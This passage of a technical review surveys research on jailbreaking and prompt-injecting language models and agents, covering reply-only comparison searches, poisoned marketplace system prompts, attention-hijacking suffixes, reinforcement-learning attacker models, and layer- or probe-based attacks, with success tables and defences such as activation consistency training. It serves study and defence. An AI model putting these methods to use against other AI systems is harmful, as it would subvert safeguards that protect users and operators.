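*Black-box Optimization of LLM Outputs by Asking for Directions* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) found that models answer poorly when an attacker who sees only replies asks them how close a candidate comes to succeeding. When asked to rate from 1 to 100 how confident it was that a picture contained a dog, an open model nearly always answered 0, 5 or 95, and small improvements in the attack left the rating unchanged.

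Models did much better when asked which of two candidates came closer to the goal. This kind of search needs only that comparison, because it keeps the better candidate and never uses the size of the difference. When the researchers checked the answers against the open model's true scores, they found that the model sometimes chose the worse candidate, but only when the two were nearly equal. More often it missed an improvement, which slows the search but doesn't misdirect it.

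Zhang and colleagues used these comparisons to optimise suffixes and didn't test prefixes. For jailbreaks, they allowed 200 queries for each of 50 harmful requests and used two language models as judges. For prompt injection they used 56 cases and counted an attack as successful if the target carried out the harmful action, such as sending an email. The table gives success rates in percent for their attack and for searches that could read log-probabilities where the interface provided them.

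| Task and target | Before the search | With log-probabilities | With replies only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-8B | 8 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak, Llama-3.1-70B | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4 Turbo | 54 | 100 | 100 |
| Jailbreak, GPT-4.1 mini | 28 | 56 | 98 |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 0 | – | 100 |
| Jailbreak, Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | – | 40 |
| Injection, Llama-3.1-70B | 42.1 | 61.4 | 75.0 |
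| Injection, GPT-4o mini | 32.1 | 85.7 | 87.5 |
| Injection, GPT-4o | 23.2 | 76.8 | 75.0 |
| Injection, Claude Haiku 3.5 | 28.6 | – | 55.4 |
| Injection, Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 26.8 | – | 62.5 |

Searches that used only replies did about as well as those that used log-probabilities, and far better on GPT-4.1 mini. The two kinds of search pursued different goals, so this doesn't show that a reply contains more information than a probability. The log-probability search pushed the model directly towards an agreeable opening, while the reply-only search asked it to compare two texts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the direct push triggered the model's defences, whereas the comparison question looked harmless.

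The jailbreak searches were also very short, averaging about 5 queries for GPT-4.1 mini, 12.5 for Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 79 for Claude Sonnet 4. They started from handwritten templates that earlier researchers had tailored to particular models, so when a search ended after five queries, most of its success was probably due to the template.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that more capable models are easier to attack in this way because they compare candidates more accurately. Their evidence comes mainly from altered images. With 1,000 queries per image, the attack fooled the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL 5% of the time, the 7-billion version 21% and the 72-billion version 47%. When comparing two images, the smallest model always chose the first, even after the researchers swapped them.

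The jailbreak results fit this conclusion less well. Claude Sonnet 4 was much harder to jailbreak than the older Sonnet 3.5, and GPT-4o mini refused to compare jailbreak prompts at all, which left the attacker with no signal. A capable model can apparently also learn not to help with the comparison. Zhang and colleagues suggest training models to refuse such questions and watching for long runs of similar queries, although both could hinder legitimate users. An attacker may not even need a reply. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, published in 2026 by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that knowing only whether a safety filter flagged each input can be enough. It advises companies to look for suspicious patterns across many requests.

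### Changing the answers to chosen questions

The attacks described so far try to make a model do something it should refuse or ignore. Pham and Le (2025), in *PARASITE*, tried to make it answer a few chosen questions wrongly and behave normally otherwise. Their assumed victims download ready-made system prompts from public marketplaces. An attacker could publish a prompt that looks like instructions for a history tutor but changes the answer to a particular political or medical question. The victim would then install the attacker's text prefix as the system prompt.

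Such a prefix has to satisfy two demands at once. If p is the system prompt, the search minimises

average of −log P(wrong answer | p, chosen question) + average of −log P(right answer | p, other question).

The search starts with a language model repeatedly rewriting the prompt after seeing which questions the target model got wrong. The attacker then replaces single words with synonyms or adds small typos, and keeps the changes that reduce the loss.

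Pham and Le call this black-box access. The label fits the first stage, which needs only replies and scores them as right or wrong. The second stage uses the loss above, which contains output probabilities, though Pham and Le say that scores computed from the output can approximate this loss. An attacker who reads the probabilities directly has the same kind of gray-box access as Hayase and colleagues.

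Pham and Le measure success with F1, a score for how many words an answer shares with the correct one. If the correct answer is "Austrian" and the model replies "he was Austrian", one of its three words is right and nothing is missing, so the F1 is 50 out of 100. Their main measure is the F1 on other questions minus the F1 on the chosen ones, which is low for attacks that simply break the model. When they adapted an existing jailbreak method to this task, Llama 2 7B scored below 5 on both kinds of question, so the difference was close to zero.

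They optimised a separate prompt for each chosen question, using ten paraphrases of that question and 20 other questions. They then tested the prompt on new paraphrases and 1,000 new questions. The table shows F1 with an ordinary system prompt and with the poisoned one.

| Target | Chosen questions, ordinary | Chosen questions, poisoned | Other questions, ordinary | Other questions, poisoned | Difference when poisoned |
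|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 54.0 | 33.4 | 73.1 | 63.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama 2 13B | 96.5 | 32.7 | 85.0 | 66.8 | 34.1 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 100.0 | 28.2 | 52.1 | 44.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95.5 | 34.9 | 56.7 | 50.3 | 15.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.3 | 52.4 | 68.2 | 71.4 | 19.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 99.6 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 61.0 | −8.5 |

The changes from the ordinary prompt are more informative than the difference in the last column, which depends on where the scores started. DeepSeek-7B, for example, had the largest fall on the chosen questions, almost 72 points, but one of the smaller differences, because it already scored poorly on the other questions. Across the models, scores fell by 21 to 72 points on the chosen questions and by 6 to 18 points on the others, except on GPT-4o mini, where scores on the other questions rose slightly. The attack was therefore selective, but it also harmed most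 models' answers to the other questions, and giving the search more of those questions to learn from did not prevent this.

The cost was about $2 per chosen question, nearly all of it for the second stage. To save money, Pham and Le tried only ten questions on each of the two OpenAI models, so the figures for those models are uncertain.

Making a model give one particular wrong answer was harder. Pham and Le tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. When Qwen2.5-7B chose between two options, its score for matching the attacker's answer rose from 41.5 with an ordinary prompt to 73.0 with the poisoned one. When it answered freely, the score rose only from 58.6 to 62.2. Pham and Le take the free answers as evidence that the prompt changes the model's understanding of the subject, but the model already got most of that score with the ordinary prompt.

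GPT-5 and three other filters flagged fewer than 7% of the poisoned prompts, but GPT-5 flagged about 81% of the prompts from the adapted jailbreak method, which were mostly gibberish. Genuine system prompts often contain typing errors too, so a filter that rejects errors would reject many harmless prompts. Correcting the errors in a finished prompt lowered the score for the attacker's answer only from 58.9 to 55.8 on DeepSeek-7B with two options. The search mostly failed without typing errors, so they seem to be more important for finding a poisoned prompt than for making it work.

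### Before or after the request

The system prompt's position is fixed, but many attackers can choose where to put their text. Most token-search research uses suffixes, partly because GCG did. In the white-box comparison by Eddoubi and colleagues, described earlier, neither position had a general advantage. Averaged over their five models, prefixes worked 52% of the time and suffixes 56%. Only the suffix's lead on Mistral-7B is clearly too large to be chance.

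Position mattered more when the researchers tried the strings on a model other than the one that produced them. On Vicuna-7B, prefixes from the four other models worked 48 to 54% of the time, and suffixes from the same models only 15 to 25%. When the researchers also tried the suffixes in front of the request and counted a success in either position, the rates rose to between 52 and 73%. Vicuna seems easily disrupted by strange text in front of a request, whichever model produced the text, and a safety test that tries only suffixes would miss this.

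### Attention hijacking

GCG usually produces strings that look like nonsense, and it was long unclear why they worked. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) traced their effect to the few marker tokens between the user's message and the reply, where the model's state determines how the reply begins.

With white-box access to Gemma2-2B, they produced 1,200 suffixes and combined them with 741 harmful requests. When they blocked attention from the suffix to the markers in successful jailbreaks, nearly all of the jailbreaks failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text had much less effect. To test whether the suffix only supplies an agreeable opening, they repeated the experiment with that opening already in place. For most suffixes, the block still stopped more than 60% of the jailbreaks.

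The reverse experiment copied the attention output at the markers from a successful attack into a failed one with the same request. Most of the failed attacks then succeeded.

They also measured how much each part of the text contributes to the attention output at the last marker. If cᵢ is the contribution of token i and c is the sum over all tokens, the share of a group of tokens T is

(Σ cᵢ over T) · c / ‖c‖².

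For example, if the suffix contributes (3, 1) and the request (1, −1), the total is (4, 0). The suffix's share is then 12/16, or 75%, and the request's is 25%. In the upper half of the network, GCG suffixes had a share more than 1.5 times that of other text in the same place, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the request's share almost disappeared. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking.

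Hijacking also helps explain why some strings are reusable. The researchers had optimised each suffix for a single request, but most worked on more than 2% of all requests and the best on 20 to 60%. Suffixes with a larger share worked on more requests, with a moderate rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer where the link was strongest. When the researchers changed GCG to reward attention from the markers to the suffix, the average suffix worked on 21% of requests instead of 11% on Gemma2, and on 9% instead of 2% on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, the average rose only from 35% to 39%.

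The same finding led to a defence that needs no training. While the model runs, the operator finds the strongest 1% of attention links from the user's text to the markers and reduces them to a tenth of their strength. The operator doesn't have to know which part of the text is an attack. Ben-Tov and colleagues tested this on 1,500 GCG prompts per model, chosen so that about 60% worked without the defence. The success rate fell to 9% on Gemma2, 16% on Qwen2.5 and 24% on Llama-3.1. Scores on two tests of ordinary usefulness fell by at most about two points. However, all the attack strings were made without the defence, and an attacker with white-box access could search for new ones with it switched on.

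It is unclear how far any of this applies to prefixes, and neither study tried the defence on them. Eddoubi and colleagues found that with prefixes, most layers attend mainly to the request, which is the opposite of hijacking. Their measurement differs, though, because they looked at attention from the first words of the reply and counted attention weights, not the size of each token's contribution. If prefixes work by altering the request's activations, the strongest links would come from the request, and weakening them could make the model worse at reading requests without removing the prefix's influence.

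## Attacker models trained to write the prefix

A token search produces either a string for one request or one fixed string for all of them. An attacker who wants a fresh string for each of many requests can instead train a second language model to read each request and write the string. This second model is the front module that outputs text. The attacker does the search once, during training, and each new string then takes only as long as the model needs to write it.

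If p_θ(x) is the string that an attacker model with weights θ writes for the request x, training adjusts θ to minimise

the average over x of −log P(y | p_θ(x), x; φ).

Most published attacker models write a suffix, or a passage placed inside a document or email that the target reads, rather than a prefix in the strict sense. Their training methods would also work for prefixes, because they depend only on how the target responds to the finished input. The success rates may not carry over, since Eddoubi and colleagues found that which position worked better varied from model to model.

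### Alternating between search and training

An early attacker model of this kind comes from Paulus, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrompter*. It is a version of Llama 2 7B without chat training, which reads a harmful request and writes a short suffix. Because no gradient passes through the suffix's discrete tokens to the attacker model, training alternates between two steps:

1. **Search.** For each training request, build a suffix one token at a time. The attacker model proposes 48 candidates for the next token, the target's probabilities give a loss for each, and the search favours the candidates with the lowest losses.
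2. **Training.** Fine-tune the attacker model to write the suffixes that the search found.

As the attacker model improves, it proposes better tokens, so the search finds better suffixes, and training on those suffixes improves the model further. Early in training, the search did worse than the gradient-based method AutoDAN (unrelated to the genetic algorithm of the same name), but later it did as well or better.

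The loss has two parts. One is the negative log-probability of an agreeable opening, with the t-th token weighted by 1/t, so the first token counts ten times as much as the tenth. The other is the negative log-probability of the suffix under an ordinary language model, which penalises gibberish and makes the suffix harder to catch with a filter for unlikely text.

During training, the attacker needs the target's log-probabilities but no gradients, a setting that Paulus and colleagues call gray-box access. Afterwards, the attacker only has to send text. Training took about 16 hours on two data-centre GPUs for a target with 7 billion parameters. The trained model wrote a suffix in one or two seconds, while GCG and AutoDAN took more than 20 minutes to optimise one for a single request. At those speeds, the time saved makes up for the training time after about 45 requests.

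The table compares the trained attacker with a single GCG suffix optimised to work on many requests. It gives success rates in percent on unseen requests. A reply counts as a success if it contains none of the listed refusal phrases.

| Target | Trained attacker, one attempt | Fixed suffix, one attempt | Trained attacker, ten attempts | Fixed suffix, ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 33.4 | 36.7 | 87.5 | 82.7 |
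| Vicuna-13B | 19.5 | 29.4 | 67.5 | 81.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 1.0 | 1.0 | 7.7 | 2.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 54.3 | 46.2 | 96.1 | 99.0 |
| Falcon-7B | 78.8 | 58.5 | 98.1 | 90.2 |
| Pythia-12B | 80.3 | 96.8 | 100 | 100 |

When limited to a single attempt, the trained attacker was no better than a fixed suffix. With GPT-4 as a stricter judge, it scored 22.7% on Vicuna-7B, against 46.0% for the fixed suffix, and it lost its lead on Mistral-7B. Its advantage is that it produces varied attempts quickly. It can generate ten in seconds, whereas GCG needs a separate optimisation for each suffix.

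The same speed helps defenders. Paulus and colleagues generated 2,000 attacks on each of two models and fine-tuned the models to refuse them. On Mistral-7B, the attacker's success rate within six attempts fell from 93.3% to 1.9%, with almost no loss on a general-knowledge test. But the rate was that low partly because the attacker had not been trained against the hardened model. When they resumed training the attacker against the hardened models, its success rate rose to about a third of what it had been against the originals.

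Paulus and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning but could not train an effective attacker with it. Later researchers did, and reinforcement learning has since become the usual method.

### Learning from replies alone

Reinforcement learning removes the need for the target's probabilities. Recent attackers mostly use a method called GRPO, or a variant of it, which repeats four steps:

1. Give the attacker model a case and sample K different strings from it.
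2. Send each string to the frozen target and score the outcome, usually 1 for success and 0 for failure.
3. Compare each score rᵢ with the rest of its group by computing Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / standard deviation.
4. Adjust θ so that strings with a positive Aᵢ become more probable and strings with a negative Aᵢ become less so.

The last step uses the gradient of the attacker model's own log-probability for each string. The attacker can compute this gradient locally and needs only the replies from the target.

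If one of eight strings succeeds, the mean score is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so A is about 2.65 for the successful string and −0.38 for each failure. The update pushes the attacker model strongly towards the successful string and slightly away from the others. If all eight fail, every score equals the mean, so every A is zero and the attacker model learns nothing from them.

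### When almost every attempt fails

If a single string succeeds with probability s, a group of K strings contains both a success and a failure with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴷ − sᴷ.

If one string in 1,000 succeeds, about 0.8% of groups of eight (1 − 0.999⁸) contain a success, and the rest provide no training signal. The share of useful groups rises to 7.7% at a success rate of 1% and to 57% at 10%. At the original rate of one in 1,000, half of the groups would contain a success if each had about 690 strings, but each success would still take about 1,000 queries.

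This problem stops reinforcement learning altogether on strong targets. In *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026), the attacker model writes a passage that an AI agent will come across while using tools, with the aim of making the agent carry out a task the user never requested. Two existing methods for training an attacker directly against OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra produced attackers that never succeeded. One of them, PISmith, encourages varied strings and gives extra weight to rare successes, but here there were no successes to weight.

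The remedy is a curriculum, which trains the same attacker model against a series of increasingly robust targets. Before each stage, the researchers freeze the attacker and check that it sometimes succeeds against the next target. The final attacker's success also depends on the first stage. When that stage used one weak model, the final attacker succeeded against Luna within ten attempts in 1.4% of cases, compared with 87.5% for a better-chosen first stage.

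The Terra results show that training can start from very little success. An attacker trained only on the first-stage model failed in all 1,800 attempts against Terra. If the attempts were independent, this result is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.17%. Training the attacker against Terra raised its rate of success within ten attempts to only 1.6%.

After a stage of training against Luna, the attacker succeeded in 1.9% of attempts against Terra. These successes came from 6.1% of the cases, so about 94% of groups of ten attempts would still have given the attacker no successes to learn from. Training from that point raised the rate of success within ten attempts to 45.0%.

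The table shows the final attacker's success rates, in percent, on AgentDyn, a set of 560 test cases for agents. The last column excludes the benchmark's GitHub tasks because the attacker had trained on them.

| Target | Trained against it? | One attempt | Ten attempts | Ten attempts, unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Luna | Yes | 69.6 | 93.8 | 92.6 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | Yes | 18.3 | 45.0 | 38.7 |
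| GPT-5.6-Sol | No | 2.9 | 7.3 | 2.9 |
| GPT-6-Luna | No | 21.4 | 47.3 | 31.8 |
| Muse-Spark-1.2 | No | 14.2 | 35.5 | 30.5 |
| GLM-5.3-flash | No | 7.7 | 22.3 | 12.1 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | No | 6.6 | 21.8 | 20.0 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | No | 71.4 | 95.4 | 95.8 |
| Qwen3.6-27B with an anti-injection defence | No | 49.0 | 87.1 | 90.5 |

The researchers lacked the budget to train an attacker against Sol, the most robust GPT-5.6 model, so the attack's low success rate on Sol is weak evidence of what a full attack could do. The attacker that later reached 45.0% on Terra started from a similar rate. Letting Terra reason for longer only slightly reduced the attack's success within ten attempts, from 48.4% at the lowest reasoning setting to 43.6% at the highest. Further training against Meta's Muse-Spark-1.2 raised the success rate on that model from 35.5% to 82.3%.

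The attacker model learns only from replies, but it also receives the user's exact request and a description of where the passage will appear, which is more information than the term "black-box" suggests. Someone planting text on a web page would usually have to guess both.

### Scoring failures against each other

Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026), in *Learning to Inject*, kept the hard target and changed the score. Their attack, AutoInject, asks a separate feedback model whether each new string looks more likely to succeed than the best one so far. The feedback model's probability of answering yes becomes part of the reward:

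reward = α × (injected task done) + β × (user's task done) + γ × (comparison score).

Two strings that both fail might get comparison scores of 0.3 and 0.6, and that difference is enough to update the attacker. The idea comes from the comparison search by Zhang and colleagues described earlier, but their search got its comparisons from the target itself. A feedback model only estimates what the target would do, so a string can gain reward without being any closer to success.

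AutoInject observes whether the agent carried out the injected task, without reading the target's probabilities or needing its full reply. An attacker could tell that the task was done if, say, the agent sent them an email. In the main experiments, AutoInject also observes whether the agent finished the user's own task. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption, realistic mainly when the attacker or a tester runs the whole environment.

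The attack writes a suffix to a fixed instruction inside the material that the agent reads. It uses reinforcement learning as a search method, restarting training for each pair of user task and injected task, with up to 260 attempts per pair. The table shows success rates in percent on AgentDojo, another benchmark for agents.

| Target | Best handwritten attack | AutoInject |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.6 | 58.0 |
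| GPT-4.1 nano | 20.5 | 48.0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 1.6 | 11.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, banking tasks only | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| Meta-SecAlign-70B, hardest tasks only | 3.1 | 21.9 |

The handwritten attacks were fixed templates, while AutoInject could try hundreds of strings, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of training. In an experiment that comes closer, Chen and colleagues turned off both the training and the feedback model on the banking tasks and kept the best string that the untrained attacker model produced. This succeeded in 90.5% of cases on GPT-4.1 nano, against 97.7% for the full method, so repeated attempts accounted for nearly all of the full method's success on this easy target.

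On GPT-5 nano, the untrained model scored 17.4%, the feedback model without training 19.4%, training without the feedback model 25.0%, and the full method 36.6%. Training and the feedback model help most when combined, and on the target where successes are rare, as expected from the calculation above.

Agents also completed more of their users' tasks under attack than without it, 90.2% compared with 80.4% on GPT-5 nano. Chen and colleagues attribute the increase to the reward for preserving the user's task. Some of it probably comes from selection, because the search stops as soon as it finds a run in which both the user's task and the attacker's succeed.

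### Training against a safety classifier

Querying a commercial model thousands of times is expensive and may get the attacker's account closed. In *RL-ATTACK*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoided this by training their attacker against Llama Guard 4, a classifier that labels prompts as safe or unsafe. The classifier is in effect a surrogate for the target, and the reward is the fall in the probability it gives to the correct label. The attacker queries the target only to test the finished prompts.

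The attacker replaces a few words or word fragments in the request instead of adding a string. The replacements often look like typing errors. The table shows the percentage of AdvBench requests that led to an unsafe reply, according to two judges. The untrained attacker uses the same substitution procedure without reinforcement learning, and PAIR is an older method in which a language model repeatedly rewrites the request.

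| Target and judge | Trained | Untrained | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Llama Guard | 18.0 | 13.0 | 2.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Llama Guard | 88.5 | 84.5 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, Llama Guard | 7.4 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Llama 2 7B, OpenAI's moderation service | 19.0 | 14.7 | 12.0 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, OpenAI's moderation service | 58.0 | 38.5 | 60.0 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, OpenAI's moderation service | 16.0 | 15.6 | 3.0 |

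Training helped in every row, but mostly by 5 points or less, with standard errors of 3 to 5 points, so only the 19.5-point gain is clearly more than noise. One likely reason most gains were small is that the attacker learns to make a prompt look harmless to a classifier, which is a different task from making a chat model comply.

Chen and colleagues also attacked BERT, a text classifier, on tests of whether one sentence follows from another. In these tests the reward came from BERT's own probabilities, which makes the access gray-box, just as access to token probabilities would, although the paper calls the whole method black-box. The trained attacker reduced BERT's accuracy to between 0.8% and 2.0%, but the untrained attacker had already reduced it to between 2.1% and 5.7%.

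### Defences facing an attacker trained against them

A trained attacker is a harder test of a defence than a list of known attacks, because defenders can train a new attacker against each defended model. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (Shah, Brinkmann and Angell, 2026) used this method to compare two defences on five open models that write out their reasoning before they answer.

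Activation consistency training starts from pairs of prompts, one clean and one containing an attack. Both end with the same few tokens, typically about six, which close the user's message and open the reply. The method trains the model so that its activations at those tokens are the same with the attack as they were for the clean prompt in the original model. If h is an activation vector, the loss is the sum, over all layers and shared tokens, of

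‖h(prompt with attack) − h_original(clean prompt)‖².

Ben-Tov and colleagues found that GCG suffixes take effect through these marker tokens. The other defence trains on outputs, teaching the model to respond to the attacked prompt with the same reasoning and answer that the original model gave to the clean one.

For prompt injection, the attacker wrote suffixes meant to make the reply begin with a planted word, and had eight tries per case. For jailbreaks, it rewrote the whole request, saw the target's replies and their scores, and had 40 tries. In both settings, it trained on the target's replies without access to its probabilities or gradients. The table gives success rates in percent. The first column of numbers shows the average for fixed, handwritten injections against activation training.

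| Model | Fixed injections, activation training | Trained injections, no defence | Trained injections, activation training | Trained injections, output training | Trained jailbreaks, no defence | Trained jailbreaks, activation training | Trained jailbreaks, output training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.2 | 100 | 63.0 | 80.6 | 100 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 96.3 | 59.3 | 94.4 | 100 | 0 | 30 |
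| Phi-4-reasoning | 34.2 | 90.9 | 49.5 | 42.6 | 97 | 0 | 15 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 39.3 | 100 | 37.0 | 57.4 | 94 | 1 | 1 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 2.0 | 100 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 88 | 33 | 57 |

Gemma-4-E4B resisted 98% of the handwritten injections but almost none of the trained attacker's, which is the clearest evidence against relying on fixed attacks. Activation training did much better against jailbreaks, and usually better than output training. It lowered scores on a general-knowledge test by 3 to 8 points.

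Even the scores of zero may reflect poorly trained attackers rather than robust targets. Shah and colleagues trained each jailbreak attacker from scratch on 15 requests. The scoring gave credit for partial success, but an attacker that gets only flat refusals still has little to learn from. *Climbing the Hill* also began with attackers that scored zero, but attacks on the same target models succeeded once training began from a better starting point. A stronger test would use an attacker first trained against a less defended model.

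The result for GPT-OSS-20B also suggests that the injection attackers could have been stronger. With eight tries, the trained attacker succeeded in 37.0% of cases, slightly below the average success rate of single handwritten injections on the same benchmark.

Shah and colleagues also tested replacing the defended model's reasoning with compliant reasoning from the undefended one. All five models with activation training still refused at least 98% of the jailbreaks, while most of the models with output training complied. The refusal seems to be determined before the reasoning begins, at the tokens that activation training targets.

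### Steering that text can't overwrite

Activation training repairs a finished model. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked whether control is harder to remove if developers build it in during pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns from general text. Their model, Mancelle-3B, has a separate channel for signals about what the upcoming text should contain. The part of the model that generates text can read this channel but can't write to it, so words in the prompt can't directly change the signals.

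The roles are reversed in their tests, where the operator steers the model towards a concept and the attacker adds a suffix meant to remove the concept from the reply while keeping the reply fluent. The attacker model has access only to the replies and is trained separately for each concept. Its reward is the drop in a graded concept score, which can differ between suffixes even when none of them removes the concept completely.

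After 40 training steps, the attacker had broken 2 of the 37 concepts that Castillo and colleagues steered with a signal computed from examples, and 1 of the 33 steered from a one-sentence description. The closest comparison is Pythia-2.8B, a model of similar size that they fine-tuned to follow steering instructions in its prompt. The attacker broke 21 of 47 concepts on Pythia with one form of instruction and 11 of 33 with another. Against steering methods added to two stronger open models, it broke as many as 95% of concepts.

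The best fine-tuned version of Pythia expressed its concepts more strongly than Mancelle-3B, which has steering built in, and still did so after a separate search in which a language model proposed up to eight suffixes (1.41 against 1.23 on a scale from 0 to 2). But Pythia lost a larger share of its score, 15% against 8%. The separate channel also did better in a test with two smaller models that shared the same data and training recipe.

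These concepts are things like topics and styles, so the results don't show that a built-in channel would stop jailbreaks. Mancelle-3B is also a weak model. It scored 35% on a general-knowledge test, compared with 57% for Qwen2.5-3B.

The protection also depends on where the attacker can add vectors. When an attacker with white-box access added four trained vectors to the input, Mancelle-3B kept 81% of its concept score, and the fine-tuned versions of Pythia kept 33 to 42%. When the attacker could also add vectors to 14 of Mancelle-3B's layers, most of the steering disappeared.

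## Access to some layers or to a public component

An attacker may have a local copy of only part of the target, such as some of its layers, the public model that a company fine-tuned to make it, or a public encoder that turns images into vectors for it. The attacker can compute gradients through this part, but the attack works only if the rest of the target responds as they expect.

### Extracting the refusal decision

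A model's layers run in order, so an attacker with the embedding table and the first k layers can compute exactly what the target computes up to layer k. They can also compute gradients of anything they measure there. They can't compute the usual attack loss, because it depends on the probability of an agreeable opening, which comes from the last layer. They instead need an objective defined on the activations at layer k.

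Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025), in *Targeting Alignment*, found such a goal in the decision to refuse. Their hypothesis is that safety training creates a classifier inside the model, which separates requests to answer from requests to refuse. They approximate it in three steps:

1. Run a set of prompts through the first k layers and record the vector at the last position.
2. Let the complete model answer each prompt, and label the prompt according to whether the model refused.
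3. Train a single linear layer to predict the label from the vector.

They did this for four chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Using about 20% of a model's layers, the extracted classifier matched the model's decisions with an F1 score above 80%. F1 combines missed refusals and false alarms, so a classifier that catches 80 of 100 refusals and wrongly predicts 20 others scores 80%. The classifier also has to copy the model's mistakes, and there can be many of these. For example, Llama 2 refused 208 of 500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench, a test set for excessive refusal.

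When the researchers trained the classifier on one set of prompts and tested it on another, it needed about half of Gemma's layers to reach an F1 of 90%, compared with about 20% on a single set. Attack prompts were even harder to classify. The researchers checked whether the extracted classifiers also predicted compliance on GCG prompts that had already jailbroken the complete models, and the results became stable only when the classifier used at least half of the layers.

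The attack keeps GCG's token search but changes its goal to finding a suffix that makes the extracted classifier predict compliance. The attacker then sends the finished prompt to the complete model. The table compares this attack with ordinary GCG on Llama 2 7B.

| | GCG on the whole model | Attack on the first half of the layers |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 22% | 70% |
| Time per prompt | about 850 seconds | 350 seconds |
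| GPU memory | 31 GB | 14 GB |

The attack on half the model probably did better because ordinary GCG optimizes for one particular opening sentence, while the classifier accepts any text that makes refusal unlikely. The number of layers also had some effect, with success on three of the four models peaking when the classifier used around 60% of them. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues suggest that later layers mix the refusal decision with information about other tasks.

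Llama 2 also had the most room for improvement. Ordinary GCG already succeeded on 91% of requests for Granite and 94% for Qwen2.5, so the main benefit on those models is less computation. The tests counted any reply that wasn't a refusal as a success, and the researchers didn't check whether the replies contained anything harmful.

Noirot Ferrand and colleagues had the complete models and describe their access as white-box. But the second step needs only the target's replies, so an attacker with the first half of the layers and chat access to the target could follow the same procedure. An attacker could have this access if, for example, an application ran the first layers on a user's phone and the rest on a server. Labelling the larger of the two prompt sets would take 1,040 queries.

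### Why early layers can be enough

*Using Mechanistic Interpretability to Craft Adversarial Attacks against Large Language Models* (Winninger, Addad and Kapusta, 2025) describes Subspace Rerouting, a method that needed even fewer layers. It uses linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, to tell harmful sentences from harmless ones. The labels come from the sentences themselves, so training the probes requires no replies from the model. In the small models tested, the probes were over 95% accurate by the third layer.

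The attack then searches for tokens that make the probes classify a harmful request as harmless. If pₖ is the probability of harm according to the probe at layer k, and αₖ is the weight given to that layer, the search minimises

−Σ αₖ log(1 − pₖ).

With a single probe and a weight of 1, lowering the probability of harm from 0.9 to 0.2 reduces the loss from 2.30 to 0.22. Each forward pass can stop at the deepest layer that has a probe. In an example from the accompanying post, *Subspace Rerouting*, the search targeted only the fifth of Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers and produced a working jailbreak in 16 seconds.

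Access to early layers can be enough for an attack because later layers receive the text only as vectors from earlier ones. If refusal depends on a signal of harm that forms early, text that stops the signal from forming can also stop the refusal. But later layers may detect the harm again. Winninger and colleagues optimised suffixes in their probe attack, and a suffix can't change the vectors of the request's own words, so the evidence of harm is still available to later layers.

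In the post, when the researchers added vectors to the activations to make a request look harmless, the activations soon drifted back towards the harmful side in later layers. With optimised suffixes, they stayed on the harmless side. However, the suffix search targeted layers 5, 8, 10 and 14 and used a stronger setting than the direct intervention, so the result doesn't show that a change at one early layer would last. The post suggests that added vectors create states that no input could produce, and that later layers correct them. Mishra and colleagues later proved that text almost surely can't reproduce such states exactly.

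Subspace Rerouting succeeded on 80 to 95% of requests across four models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. The researchers judged the replies using a list of refusal phrases and a language model, and checked unclear cases by hand. Ordinary GCG ran for about an hour and a half on one request to Gemma 2 2B and produced the agreeable opening, but the model then refused. An attack that targets the signal of harm doesn't rely on the opening to prevent a refusal.

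However, the attack is limited by its probes, which were trained on harmful examples mostly about hacking. As a result, many of the optimised prompts about bombs scored well on the probe but led the models to write harmless Python code with a class named "Bomb". The post also notes that Gemma often turned the conversation to something harmless, and that the experiments only covered models of up to 3 billion parameters because they ran on a personal computer.

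Winninger and colleagues used the complete model to find which layers and attention heads influence refusal most. An attacker with only the early layers would have to guess, or test different choices on the target. The attacker's layers also have to match the target's, and they may no longer match after the operator fine-tunes the target.

### Attacks built on the public base model

Companies often make their own models by fine-tuning a public one. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied an attacker who has all the weights of the public base model and knows that the target was fine-tuned from it. The attacker can't query the target while building the attack and knows nothing about the fine-tuning data. Tan and colleagues call this "no-box" access to the target. It counts as gray-box access here because the attacker has the weights of a closely related model.

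The base models in the study are chat models that already have safety training. An attacker may learn from a company which base model it used. Tan and colleagues also cite tests that identify the base model with over 90% accuracy from a service's replies.

They began by running GCG on several base models and trying the resulting prompts on five fine-tuned versions of each. Prompts built on a target's own base model transferred best. Even so, GCG's success fell by between 44% and 68% when the attacker ran it on the base model instead of the target.

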